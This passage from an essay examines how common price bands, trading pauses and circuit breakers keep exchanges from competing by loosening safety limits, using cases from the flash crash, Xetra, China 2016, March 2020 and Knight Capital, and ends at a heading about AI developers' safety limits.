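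Firms at every level of the market told the interviewers that they wanted regulators to define good practice and check that others followed it. This would make sense if competition was leading the firms to skip checks. Even without a rule, they had some reason to be careful, since an accident can drive customers away. Three retail brokers stopped sending orders to Knight Capital for a time after its runaway program in August 2012.

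If exchanges had run the basic checks, as FIA's group had proposed, brokers could not have competed by skipping them. Some commenters suggested something similar to the SEC, but the SEC left the main responsibility with brokers. Exchanges could still have competed over checks, since Clark found that they differed in how many checks they ran and how long the checks took.

### When one exchange slows down

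Exchanges face this problem more acutely when one stops trading a stock and others continue. During the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by more than 5% within minutes and soon recovered. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) alone used a safeguard called liquidity replenishment points. When a stock's price triggered one, the NYSE slowed and paused trading in that stock so that more buyers and sellers could arrive, while other exchanges kept trading it.

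Twelve days later, the staffs of the CFTC and SEC issued *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). One of their working hypotheses, according to Euromoney's *FX comment*, was that the NYSE's slowdowns had made the fall worse. The SEC's chairman, Mary Schapiro, said that "disparate trading rules and conventions across the exchanges" had aggravated the disruption. The likely mechanism is that a seller who finds the NYSE paused sends the order to an exchange where fewer buyers are waiting, and the order pushes the price down further than it would have on the NYSE.

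An exchange that halts alone may lose business to its rivals, which would give it a reason to loosen its limits. Even if it loses very little business, its halt may add to the disorder on other exchanges. In the two-firm game, only loose limits harmed others, but here the harm would come from a tight limit that the other exchanges did not share. This harm is a reason to halt all the exchanges together, whether or not they are competing to loosen their limits.

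Two studies of the NYSE, summarised by Clapham, Gomber and Panz, show that when one exchange stops or delays trading in a stock, prices elsewhere can be volatile whether or not trading moves there. Fabozzi and Ma (1988) found that when the NYSE halted a stock, trading in it elsewhere declined but its price there became more volatile. Chakrabarty and colleagues (2011) found that trading elsewhere rose when the NYSE opened a stock late. Those trades helped to reveal what the stock was worth, but they were far more expensive than usual and took place at very volatile prices.

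### German stocks during a halt

In a larger European study, *Coordination of Circuit Breakers?*, Clapham, Gomber and Panz examined the 30 leading German stocks from January 2011 to September 2015. The main market for these stocks was Deutsche Börse's Xetra. When a stock's price moved too far, Xetra stopped continuous trading in it for two to two and a half minutes and collected orders for a single auction. Its three main rivals, Chi-X, Bats and Turquoise, did not halt trading and only rejected individual orders far from the market price.

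Subrahmanyam's 1994 model predicts that when one market halts trading, traders will move to the markets that stay open and make prices there more volatile. A study of 2,337 halts on Xetra found the reverse. The table gives averages for the halted stock.

| | 15 minutes before | During the halt | 15 minutes after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading per minute on Xetra | €630,000 | €220,000 | €740,000 |
| Trading per minute on the three rivals | €320,000 | €40,000 | €350,000 |
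| Xetra's share of trading | 66% | 79% | 68% |
| Price volatility on the rivals | 0.09% | 0.06% | 0.07% |
| Gap between best buying and selling prices on the rivals | 0.10% | 0.41% | 0.11% |

Trading on the rivals fell by 86%, although it was still allowed, and Xetra's share rose. Trading on Xetra was higher after the halt than before it, which suggests that many traders had waited instead of going elsewhere. Prices on the rivals fluctuated less, but the gap between buying and selling prices was about four times as wide, so trading immediately cost much more.

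The researchers attribute this partly to high-frequency traders, whose programs buy on one market and sell on another. These traders use Xetra's price as a guide and need Xetra to undo their positions cheaply, so they largely withdraw when it halts trading. The researchers conclude that exchanges do not need to coordinate their halts, as long as traders turn to the dominant market in times of stress.

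*Market impacts of circuit breakers* (Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues, 2020) found a similar result in a broader sample of 10,000 shares and other financial instruments on EU markets between April and December 2016. When a stock's main market halted trading in it, trading on the smaller markets dried up as investors waited for the main market's auction price. The researchers call this a "hidden" circuit breaker. On 24 June 2016, after the UK voted to leave the EU, exchanges halted stocks about 1,250 times. Each exchange applied its own rules, and the researchers report no market-wide problem.

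### Why exchange halts survived competition

Xetra kept its halts for almost five years while its main rivals had none. Its share of trading in the German stocks fell from 69% to 61.5% during that time, but the halts are unlikely to be the reason. The study's data include 3,048 halts before exclusions, or about one per stock every 12 trading days. They took up well under 0.1% of trading time, so even losing all business during every halt would have barely reduced Xetra's share.

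A broker's pre-trade check delays every order, including the great majority that are sound, while most customers would rarely encounter a halt. How much business a firm loses by setting a limit depends on how often customers notice it. This may explain why naked access attracted so much business while halts on a single exchange did not drive much away.

Competition may affect halt rules. Draus and Van Achter (2012) write in *Circuit Breakers and Market Runs* that European markets saw their halt rules as "a competitive element to attract order flow", though they mention this in passing and do not test it. Such competition would not necessarily loosen the rules, because some traders may prefer an exchange that protects them from extreme prices.

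Exchanges have chosen different rules. Guillaumie and colleagues found that halts lasted 10 minutes on average in Milan and 12 in Brussels, but about 4 on the other exchanges they studied. EU law now requires every exchange to be able to halt or constrain trading, but leaves them considerable freedom over the details. UK exchanges also generally set their own thresholds, according to Markets Media. If competition had strongly favoured short halts, Milan and Brussels would probably have shortened theirs, though nine months of data cannot show whether they were starting to.

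The German result depends heavily on Xetra's size. Traders waited for it to reopen because it handled about two-thirds of the trading and set the price that everyone else used. If an exchange with 5% of the trading halted alone, its customers could trade almost as well elsewhere, so it would lose their orders during the halt and do little to calm the market.

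## How price bands, circuit breakers and collars bind everyone

After the flash crash of May 2010, US exchanges stopped deciding separately when to pause trading in a falling stock. In June 2010 they and FINRA, the industry body that supervises brokers, began a trial of pauses that applied on every exchange. A pause stops later trades, but it can't prevent the first few at a bad price. In April 2011 the same group proposed price bands, called limit up-limit down, which block those trades in advance. The SEC approved the bands as a trial in May 2012, and they took effect on 8 April 2013 (SEC, 2019). It made them permanent in April 2019, after fourteen amendments and six extensions.

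The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Notice of Filing of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) contains the full text of the rules in force in 2026. The exchanges made no substantive changes to them in 2025, according to the LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026).

### How the bands follow a stock's price

Nasdaq and the Securities Industry Automation Corporation act as data processors for the US stock market, gathering trades and quotes from every venue and publishing them. A single processor handles each stock and also calculates and broadcasts the stock's price bands, so every venue uses the same upper and lower price limits.

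The bands are set a fixed percentage above and below a reference price, which is the average price of the stock's eligible trades over the previous five minutes. The processor recalculates this average continuously, but it changes the reference price only if the new average differs from it by at least 1% and the current reference price has been in force for at least 30 seconds. As a result, the bands follow a gradual fall but lag behind a sudden one.

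The percentage depends on the stock's tier and its closing price the day before. Tier 1 covers stocks in the S&P 500 and the Russell 1000 (another index of large companies), as well as heavily traded exchange-traded funds. Tier 2 covers nearly all other stocks.

| Previous closing price | Tier 1 | Tier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Above $3 | 5% | 10% |
| $0.75 to $3 | 20% | 20% |
| Below $0.75 | 15 cents or 75%, whichever is less | 15 cents or 75%, whichever is less |

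In the last 25 minutes of the trading day, the percentages double for all Tier 1 stocks and for Tier 2 stocks priced at $3 or less.

Until the 2019 changes, the bands were also twice as wide for the first 15 minutes of trading, when prices fluctuate most. The exchanges found that narrowing them at 9:45 a.m. caused problems, because quotes that had been inside the bands were suddenly outside. One trade association pointed out that more than 21% of all limit states and pauses came in the next five minutes. The exchanges proposed using the narrower bands from the start, although their own data suggested that this could quadruple the number of interruptions in early trading. They expected traders to adjust their quotes, and the SEC agreed to the change. With a common number, the exchanges and the SEC still have to trade off stopping bad orders against stopping good ones, but they do it once for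 the whole market.

### What happens when a $100 stock falls

Suppose a stock in the S&P 500 has traded 900 times in the past five minutes, always at $100. Its bands are $95 and $105. At 11:00:00 a fund's faulty program starts selling.

1. By 11:00:20 there have been 300 more trades, at an average of $98. The average of all 1,200 trades is $99.50, which is only 0.5% lower, so the reference price stays at $100 and the lower band at $95.
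2. At 11:00:30 nobody is left who will pay $95 or more, and the lowest price that any seller is asking falls to $95. The stock enters a limit state, and the processor marks the quote so that everyone knows. Buyers can still bid $94, but no venue may let anyone sell to them at that price.
3. The market now has 15 seconds to recover. If buyers take all the shares on offer at $95, or the sellers withdraw them, the limit state ends and the processor immediately calculates new bands.
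4. In this case neither happens. At 11:00:45 the exchange that lists the stock must declare a five-minute pause. All trading in the stock stops on every venue, though venues may still display bids and offers.
5. At 11:05:45 the listing exchange tries to reopen the stock with an auction, in which all trades take place at one price. The bands don't apply to this auction. If the price is $93, that becomes the new reference price, and the new bands are $88.35 and $97.65. Other venues can resume trading once they have these bands.

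The stock has still fallen by 7% and can fall further, but the bands make a large fall take minutes instead of seconds, which gives people time to intervene. In the SEC's earlier example, staff needed two minutes to notice a faulty program. A five-minute pause would leave them three minutes to switch it off before trading resumed.

Slower selling might not have caused a pause. If 450 trades at an average of $97 had followed the original 900, the average would have been $99. The lower band would have moved down to $94.05 once the old reference price had been in effect for 30 seconds.

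The LULD Plan Operating Committee reported 97,195 limit states and 10,763 pauses for 2025, or about 43 pauses per trading day. Most of them affected smaller companies. The thousand or so large companies in Tier 1 had less than one pause a day combined.

The reopening rules became stricter after the morning of 24 August 2015, when trading in many stocks paused repeatedly. Since November 2017, other venues have had to wait for the listing exchange's auction, which brings buyers and sellers together in one place, before resuming trading. If the listing exchange's systems fail, however, trading can resume elsewhere after at least ten minutes, with bands three times as wide for the first 30 seconds.

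### Common bands for overnight trading

Some private venues let customers trade US stocks at night, when the daytime bands do not apply. These venues generally chose to reject orders more than 20% away from a recent price, though no common rule required it. This is evidence that competition does not always loosen limits. But these limits lose the venues very little business. The exchanges estimated, using data from one venue, Blue Ocean, that similar bands would affect less than 0.1% of overnight volume.

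ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026) reported that major exchanges were due to start overnight trading late on Sunday 6 December 2026. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) had approved common price bands in August for all venues open between 9 p.m. and 4 a.m. The lower band is 20% below the lower of two prices, the official close and the last sale as of 7:45 p.m., and the upper band is 20% above the higher. If a stock closes at $100 and its last sale as of 7:45 p.m. is at $104, it can trade overnight between $80 and $124.80.

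Blue Ocean's own limit uses only the price from 7:30 p.m. If that price were $104, the allowed range would be $83.20 to $124.80. The common limit is therefore slightly looser than the one Blue Ocean had chosen for itself.

There are no automatic pauses at night, because the exchanges doubted that enough traders would be present for a good reopening auction. They plan to study the first months of trading and propose more elaborate bands in 2027.

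### How the market-wide circuit breaker works

A price band applies to a single stock, while the market-wide circuit breaker stops trading in all stocks when the whole market falls sharply. The SEC first approved such a rule in 1988, after the crash of October 1987, and made the current version permanent in *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing of Amendment* (2022).

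The original thresholds were set in points on the Dow Jones index. A fall of 250 points, then about 12%, halted trading for an hour. As share prices rose, 250 points became a smaller percentage, only 4.5% by July 1996. The SEC raised the threshold to 350 points, but in October 1997 a fall of about 4.5% triggered the first halt, which the industry considered unjustified. Regulators then switched to percentages, starting at 10%. The market fell 9% in the flash crash, which was too little to trigger a halt.

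All US stock exchanges and FINRA adopted the current rules in 2012, according to the Federal Register (2020). The rules depend on how the S&P 500 compares with its previous close. If the index closed at 5,000, the next day's rules would be as follows (times are in New York time).

| Fall in the S&P 500 | Index level | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 4,650 | Halt of at least 15 minutes | Trading continues |
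| 13% | 4,350 | Halt of at least 15 minutes | Trading continues |
| 20% | 4,000 | Market closes for the day | Market closes for the day |

A rise in the index never triggers a halt, and the 7% and 13% levels can each trigger one only once a day. NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024) explains that if the index recovers after a 7% halt and then falls to 4,650 again, trading continues unless it reaches 4,350, the 13% level.

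The rule also has to cover products whose value depends on share prices. An investor who can't sell shares might instead sell futures, which are contracts to trade at a later date, or buy options, which give a right to buy or sell at a set price. Janardanan and colleagues found that when futures had hit a price limit, options prices still helped predict the next day's futures price. This suggests that traders were working out the price partly through options.

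US options exchanges halt whenever the stock market does. Falls of 7% halted the market four times in March 2020, and the options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades that arrived after the halts had begun. Cancelling these trades means that an exchange that is slow to stop doesn't keep the extra business.

According to CME Group's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the Chicago exchange company halts its S&P 500 futures during the day only if the stock market's circuit breaker trips. It reopens them ten minutes after the halt begins, five minutes before stocks can start to reopen. If the futures fall 7% and the index doesn't, the futures keep trading, but CME rejects any offer to sell at a lower price.

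### Price collars apply on only one exchange

A price collar is a range that one exchange applies to orders or auctions on its own market. NYSE Arca, a sister exchange of the NYSE, uses collars when it reopens its listed stocks after a market-wide halt. Its computers look for an auction price within the collar. If there isn't one, they widen the collar and try again five minutes later. Every broker that sends an order to the auction faces the same collar. On the NYSE itself, firms called designated market makers run the reopening auctions for its listed stocks and can set the price by hand.

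An Arca collar applies to all of Arca's brokers, but not to other exchanges. After a pause in a single stock, traders can't avoid the listing exchange's collar by going elsewhere, because other venues normally have to wait for that exchange's auction before they resume trading. The common pause therefore keeps the exchange from losing orders to other venues when traders dislike its collar.

Outside US trading hours, CME's S&P 500 futures can't trade more than 7% above or below their afternoon price. Trading also pauses for two minutes if the price moves more than 3.5% within an hour. For energy futures, trading halts for two minutes after a 10% move within an hour, according to CME Group's *Understanding Price Limits and Circuit Breakers*. A trader can't escape these limits by changing brokers, because CME applies them to everyone on its market. But they don't bind an exchange elsewhere that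 offers a similar contract.

Nikkei 225 futures traded in both Osaka and Singapore, and Osaka limited how far its price could move within a day. *Intraday trading halts in the Nikkei futures market* (Martens and Steenbeek, 2001) found that Osaka's limit generally failed to reduce volatility or prevent price jumps, partly because its traders could use Singapore instead. *Race to the Center*, a 1996 IMF study, found that when one of the two exchanges required larger deposits from traders, its trading volume fell and business moved to the other. The study attributed part of Osaka's loss of market share to higher trading costs, including those deposits.

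This is much better evidence than the halts on Germany's Xetra that customers leave a stricter exchange. Most traders waited during those halts. Xetra's rivals relied on its prices, whereas Singapore was probably a good enough substitute for Osaka that traders did not need to wait. Osaka still sets its own limit, and in an example from its owner, JPX, the futures can move about 8% in either direction.

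Some of the world's largest futures exchanges also choose to have daily price limits. Reiffen and Buyuksahin (2010) call this a puzzle in *The Puzzle of Privately-Imposed Price Limits*, because an exchange that restricts traders should lose business if traders prefer freedom. One likely explanation is that trading in a futures contract tends to concentrate on a single exchange, so traders who dislike its limits have nowhere better to go, and the exchange can be cautious without a common rule.

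### What makes a price band hard to undercut

Everyone can see a price band, so a customer can't mislead an exchange about it. The processor broadcasts the same two numbers to all venues, and a venue that hasn't yet received them may calculate its own, but only from the same reference price. A broker's credit limit is usually private, so when a customer claims that another broker offers more credit, the first broker may raise its own limit without being able to check the claim.

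The trigger is also mechanical. When a limit state lasts 15 seconds, the listing exchange has to pause the stock, even if an important customer or the company itself would rather it didn't. The plan leaves some other decisions to people. For example, the listing exchange may choose whether to pause a stock when the best bid is below the lower band but sellers are still asking prices inside the bands, and it decides whether to halt a stock overnight. These choices leave more room for lobbying, but a halt applies on the other exchanges too, so the listing exchange doesn't lose orders to them by being cautious.

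The price bands cover almost every competitor, including all exchanges and the private venues that brokers run. An exchange can't withdraw without the SEC's approval, and new exchanges have to join. The SEC made joining a condition of approving the Texas Stock Exchange, which filed to join in June 2026 (SEC, 2026).

The bands still do not cover all trading. They exclude options, as well as rights and warrants, which let their owners buy shares at a set price. The exchanges also chose not to apply the bands between 4 a.m. and 9:30 a.m., when companies often publish their results, so that prices could respond to the news. FINRA lists some trades that may take place outside the bands, none of which change the stock's official last price.

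Finally, a supervisor can check whether venues comply. Venues report the price and time of their trades, so the SEC can compare each trade with the bands in force at that moment. Checking whether a broker has set an "appropriate" credit limit is much harder, because it requires a judgement about the broker and its customers. A single trade outside the bands does not prove that a venue broke the rule, which requires only that it have procedures reasonably designed to prevent such trades. But if a venue regularly allowed them in order to win business, the pattern would appear in its trade reports.

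Supervision of the market-wide circuit breaker includes industry-wide tests. The NYSE must take part in them, and its members must tell it if their systems can't process the test messages. After a real halt, the exchanges have six months to send the SEC an analysis.

Together, these features mean that an exchange doesn't lose business to rivals by being cautious while the band is restricting trades. Suppose the lower band is $95 and a fund wants to sell at $94. If only one exchange had this limit, the fund would take its order to another. With a common band, every other venue must refuse the order too, so the fund has to raise its price, wait, or reduce its risk with some other product.

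A venue that secretly broke the price band could still win business, as in the two-firm game, so the band needs a penalty to deter breaches. If nearly every breach shows up in trade records, the fine can be about half the size it would need to be if inspectors caught only half of them.

A price band keeps a cautious venue from losing orders to its rivals only if those orders are priced outside the band. Under a 5% band, an exchange that refused trades more than 3% from the reference price would still lose orders between 3% and 5%. Similarly, if Blue Ocean keeps its overnight limit of $83.20 in the earlier example, a customer who wants to sell at $81 can go to an exchange that follows the common limit of $80. A venue that thinks the common limit is too loose therefore still has the same competitive reason to relax its own limit until it matches the common one.

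## What common trading limits have and have not achieved

When every exchange must refuse the same orders, none can win business by accepting them. But such a rule could still fail to reduce harm, or even make crashes worse. There are therefore two separate questions about US price bands and circuit breakers: whether they stopped exchanges from competing by loosening their limits, and whether they reduced harm.

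### Exchanges gave up their own price limits

Before the common bands, a US exchange that wanted to calm a falling stock often had to act alone. The NYSE slowed trading through its liquidity replenishment points while other exchanges kept trading, and by 2013 it and a sister exchange handled only 12% to 13% of trading. Nasdaq planned a safeguard called the Volatility Guard, which would have stopped its own trading in any of 100 stocks for 60 seconds after a sharp move. *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan and Associated Events* (Moise and Flaherty, 2017) reports that Nasdaq shelved its plan in June 2011, when the common bands were being prepared, and that the NYSE abolished its replenishment points in January 2015.

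The exchanges have since asked for stricter common rules at least once. They proposed the narrower opening bands that the SEC approved in 2019, although they expected them to cause more interruptions. Exchanges competing to loosen their limits would be unlikely to do that. Still, nobody has measured how they would have behaved without the bands. Xetra kept its halts for years while its main rivals had none, so some US exchanges might also have stayed cautious without common rules.

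### Bad trades and volatility under the bands

In the flash crash of May 2010, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from prices a few minutes earlier. The exchanges later cancelled these trades. The bands should make such trades much rarer. Moise and Flaherty, who worked at the SEC, compared cancelled trades before the flash crash reforms, under the common pauses that began in June 2010, and under the bands.

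Overall, they found no reduction in cancelled trades compared with the earlier pauses. Cancellations did fall in the first phase of the bands, which covered only Tier 1, the larger stocks. But they also fell for smaller stocks, which had no bands yet, so something else was probably responsible. Once all stocks had bands, cancellations were higher than under the earlier pauses. (The data don't show why an exchange cancelled a trade, so this is an imperfect count of mistakes.)

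More favourably, they also found that prices tended to return after a pause to the range that the bands had allowed before it. This suggests that many pauses came during a brief shortage of buyers or sellers, when anyone who traded would have got a poor price.

Hautsch and Horvath (2017), in *How Effective are Trading Pauses?*, tested whether pauses calm the market. From 1,513 pauses on Nasdaq between June 2010 and June 2014, they selected 195 with enough trading before and after. They compared these with 1,755 occasions when the same stocks moved more than 5% in five minutes between January 2009 and May 2010, before the common pauses existed.

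Volatility was about twice as high after a pause as after a large price move without one, and the difference lasted about 30 minutes. Volatility was also higher in the half-hour before the pause. But traders used the pause to place orders against the direction of the price move, and these orders were a useful guide to where the price would settle. The published version of the study, Hautsch and Horvath (2019), still concluded that pauses add volatility rather than cool the market.

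The comparison may exaggerate the harm. Before the bands, a stock had to move 10% to cause a pause, while 5% was enough for the comparison group, so some of the extra volatility may reflect bigger shocks.

Kasahara and Yamada (2026), in *Effectiveness of Trading Pauses*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the Tokyo Stock Exchange. Pauses there reduced volatility afterwards and narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices. The benefits were greatest for stocks that trade infrequently, and smaller for volatile stocks that had recently lost value, particularly when the whole market was falling. But pauses are most common when the whole market is falling. In March 2020, more than 28% of stocks listed on the NYSE or Nasdaq had at least one pause, compared with 1.4% in January, according to Law360's *March Trading Halts May Complicate Securities Class Actions*.

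The exchanges' own evaluation adds little because it did not estimate what would have happened without the bands. In it, the LULD Plan Operating Committee reported 22% more pauses in 2025 than in 2024 and saw no need to adjust the bands. None of this research examines whether firms use a pause to find a faulty program and switch it off, which is the benefit that matters most for human oversight.

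### The funds that kept halting in August 2015

On Monday 24 August 2015, a fall in Asian share prices spread to the US, where trading opened with a wave of selling. Most of the trading pauses that day were in exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of investments but trade like a single stock. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* counted 1,278 pauses, of which 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products. Some of those 327 paused repeatedly, while 80% of all exchange-traded products never paused.

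A fund's price normally stays close to the value of the shares it holds, because traders buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. They can't do this safely if they don't know what the shares are worth. That morning the NYSE opened many stocks late. Five minutes into the session, it had opened only 38% of its S&P 500 stocks, according to an SEC staff note reproduced in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*. Gerig and Murphy's *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* found that the pauses resulted from a surge in trading just as the traders who usually stand ready to buy and sell were pulling back.

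The pauses may have prolonged the trouble. Pollackov (2017), in *SEC Moves to Amend Circuit Breaker Rules*, argued that the bands can make it harder to see what a fund is worth and stop its price from recovering after a sharp drop. Pollackov worked for a company that sells such funds, but the complaint fits what happened. Each exchange also still had its own rules for reopening after a common pause. The SEC attributed part of the disorder to NYSE Arca's rules, according to the title of Financial Advisor's *NYSE Arca Rules Partly Responsible for August ETF Rout, SEC Says*.

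Meanwhile, the market-wide circuit breaker, which had a threshold of 7%, didn't trip because its data were out of date. At the worst point, the largest S&P 500 fund was down 7.8%, and the latest prices of the shares it held implied a fall of 8%. But the official index was down only 5.2%, because it used Friday's closing prices for stocks that the NYSE had not yet opened. Every exchange relied on that index, so none halted trading.

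The exchanges then adopted the common rule that other venues must normally wait for the listing exchange's auction, and NYSE Arca began widening its price collars in steps.

Some evidence suggests that these collars helped. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), a study by the exchanges with advice from large trading firms, found that when trading resumed after the market-wide halts of March 2020, exchange-traded products with widening collars were less likely to pause again than those without them. Nasdaq, which had lacked such collars, later adopted them.

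### Selling before the halt

Traders who expect a halt may hurry to sell before it begins. Their selling pushes the price towards the threshold and makes the halt more likely, which economists call the magnet effect.

Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, built a model that compares the same market with and without a circuit breaker. Vereckey, in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, explains how the effect arises in it:

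1. During a halt, investors can't buy or sell in response to news, so it is risky to be holding shares when one begins.
2. As the market approaches the threshold, some investors sell to avoid being stuck.
3. Other investors will take those shares only at a lower price. This brings the market closer to the threshold and gives everyone else more reason to sell.

For example, someone who has borrowed money to buy shares may need to sell quickly if the shares fall. When the market is down 6.5% and trading will halt at 7%, that investor might sell at once, even if they would otherwise have waited.

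This danger arises partly because the limit is common. If one exchange halts, a trader who needs to sell can try another, but if they all halt together, the trader must sell before the halt or be stuck. A rule that ends a race between exchanges may therefore cause their customers to rush to sell.

Chen and colleagues tested the model on S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020. As the market approached a threshold, trading increased, further sharp falls became more likely, and volatility rose increasingly fast. An advantage of this method is that it uses years of trading instead of a handful of halts. But bad news can also make prices fall and fluctuate more, so some of this pattern might have appeared without a circuit breaker.

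A circuit breaker can also prevent a rush to sell. *Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) models traders who may sell merely because they fear that buyers will be scarce later. In the model, a well-set circuit breaker stops this by limiting how much they can trade. In theory, then, a circuit breaker could either prevent or worsen a rush to sell, depending largely on where its threshold is set.

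### China's four-day circuit breaker

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016, after a turbulent year for its shares. A 5% move in an index of 300 large companies halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. On 4 January, the first day of trading under the rule, the index fell 5%. Within minutes of trading resuming, the loss reached 7%. On 7 January the market hit both thresholds within half an hour of opening. The regulator suspended the rule that evening.

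Wang, Kim and colleagues found in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* that the halts failed to stabilise the market and delayed the adjustment of prices to new information. Bad economic news was also pushing prices down that week, so the rule doesn't explain the whole fall. But the rule was poorly designed for its market. Chen told Vereckey that a threshold should reflect how much prices normally fluctuate, and that China therefore needed a wider one than the US.

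The two thresholds were also only two percentage points apart. After the first halt, a further fall of that size would prevent everyone from selling until the next day, so investors had a strong reason to sell as soon as they could.

The US had made a similar mistake. After its first market-wide halt, on 27 October 1997, trading resumed at 3:06 p.m., and by 3:30 the Dow Jones index had fallen another 200 points, which closed the market for the day. The total loss was 7.2%, which many in the industry thought did not justify closing the market. They also suspected that the narrow gap between the thresholds and the threat of an early close had added to the selling after the first halt.

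### Four US halts in March 2020

The current US thresholds of 7%, 13% and 20% are further apart, and only the 20% threshold closes the market for the day. As the Covid-19 pandemic spread in March 2020, the S&P 500 reached the 7% threshold four times in ten days.

| Date | Halt began (New York time) | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
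| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The rule worked very well at binding competitors. More than 9,000 stocks and funds stopped trading on time, so no exchange could attract sellers by staying open. The main gap was in futures, where CME staff heard about each halt on a conference call and then stopped trading manually, a process that took about a minute. Customers traded about 4,400 contracts in the meantime, and CME let those trades stand.

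It is harder to tell whether the halts reduced harm. The MWCB Working Group concluded that they appeared to have calmed the market, since prices fluctuated less after trading resumed. But the group had no equally large falls without a halt for comparison, and prices usually settle down after the first few minutes of trading anyway. Chen saw no obvious signs of dysfunction as the market approached the threshold, and thought the market would probably have been fine without the halts.

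Research by the WFE, the trade association of the world's exchanges, found that selling pressure eased after the halts and that traders tended to hold back just before them, which is the opposite of the magnet effect. The Working Group also rejected the magnet effect. On all four days, it noted, the market kept falling after the halt but did not reach 13%, and on 11 March it fell 6.07% but did not reach 7%.

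These observations are weak evidence, because they don't show whether traders were rushing to sell just before the market reached 7%. Three of the four halts came in the first six minutes of trading, one after a single second, so there was little time for a rush to build. Only the halt on 18 March provides much of a test. The magnet effect probably matters in some markets, especially where the thresholds are tight, but it is unlikely to have been the main cause of the US halts in 2020.

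### Knight Capital's unconnected limit

Price bands and circuit breakers apply the same numerical limits to all firms. The SEC's market access rule requires all brokers to check orders but does not set common numerical limits. It had been in force for more than a year when Knight Capital's trading program went wrong on 1 August 2012.

According to the SEC's 2013 order against Knight, the firm was installing new software on eight servers, and a technician missed one. That server still contained an old program, which the new orders accidentally switched on. The program kept sending orders to exchanges without registering that earlier ones had already traded. In 45 minutes, while trying to fill 212 customer orders, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold another $3.15 billion that it would have to buy back. It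 lost more than $460 million.

Knight had a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted shares, but no software stopped the firm from sending orders once the account exceeded it. Staff had to notice the problem themselves. Before trading opened, Knight's systems had sent 97 internal emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the rule.

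The rule required every broker to have working controls, but the SEC did not inspect Knight's closely enough beforehand to discover that they didn't work. Knight bore most of the loss itself and needed an emergency investment to survive, so it had a strong reason to connect its $2 million limit to its trading system, but it had not done so. In the two-firm game, a firm that would lose this much in an accident stays cautious, but firms in the game know what their own systems can do.

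The common pauses offered little protection either. At that time they did not start operating until 9:45 a.m., when a third of the 45 minutes had already passed. After that, a pause still required a 10% price move within five minutes. A firm can buy a dangerous quantity of shares without moving any single price that quickly, so markets need limits on firms as well as on prices.

### Competition over speed and hours

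Price bands leave firms free to compete on speed. Two firms that react to the same news still race to trade at any price inside the band. Firms were already racing before the US bands existed, so the bands did not cause this competition.

Exchanges can also compete by opening for longer. Private venues were the first to offer overnight trading, at hours when no common bands applied. *US stock markets launch overnight trading* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reported that NYSE Arca, Nasdaq and others extended their trading to 23 hours a day, five days a week, on 6 December 2026. Overnight trading had made up only 0.8% of US trading between April and June 2026. The exchanges mainly wanted to serve overseas investors, and there is no sign that they were trying to escape the daytime bands.

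The exchanges planned to introduce common overnight bands on the same date, but the LULD Plan letter proposing the bands made clear that the exchanges could start overnight trading without them. So in principle, they could have begun competing for overnight orders before the common limit was ready.

The overnight bands are also much wider than the daytime ones, especially for cheap stocks. Under the SEC's order, each band must be at least $3 from the reference price for any stock that closes at $1 or more. A small company's $5 stock can therefore trade between $2 and $8 at night, compared with $4.50 to $5.50 during most of the day.

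Even with the overnight bands, the common limits cover only 13.5 of the 23 trading hours, from 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m. and from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. The gaps are from 4 a.m. to 9:30 a.m. and from 4 p.m. to 8 p.m. The market-wide circuit breaker operates only during the daytime session. The trading firm Optiver asked in *Market-wide circuit breakers* for coordinated halts in the extended hours too. Its request is consistent with the hockey players' position, since a firm may want a common limit that it wouldn't adopt alone.

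### When everyone shares the same mistake

The trading record supports the third premise, that a common rule removes the penalty for caution, but only for what the rule limits and only when and where it applies. Within that scope, an exchange could refuse a badly priced order or halt a falling market without losing the business to another exchange. The evidence on whether common rules made markets safer is mixed, and China's rule may well have made its market less safe.

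Under a common limit, a mistake in the rule also affects every exchange. Suppose ten exchanges each have a one-in-ten chance of choosing a threshold that makes a crash worse. On average, one exchange gets it wrong, whether they choose separately or together. But the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten if they choose together and one in ten billion if they choose independently, in which case a seller can almost always find an exchange with a better rule.

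Real exchanges don't choose their limits independently, and differences between those limits can cause harm, as the NYSE's slowdowns may have done in the flash crash. A single common rule is also quicker to correct than many separate ones. When China's regulator withdrew its circuit breaker after four days, the change applied to everyone at once.

But before anyone can correct a common limit, they need to know that it is wrong, which is harder to tell when everyone follows the same rule. All US exchanges adopted the trading pauses together, so Hautsch and Horvath had to compare them with price moves from an earlier period. People could see that widening collars helped in March 2020 because Nasdaq didn't yet have them. Regulators can preserve some basis for comparison by introducing a common limit in stages. The price bands applied only to large stocks at first, so Moise and Flaherty could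 tell that cancelled trades were also falling where there were no bands.

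## AI developers' own safety limits under competition

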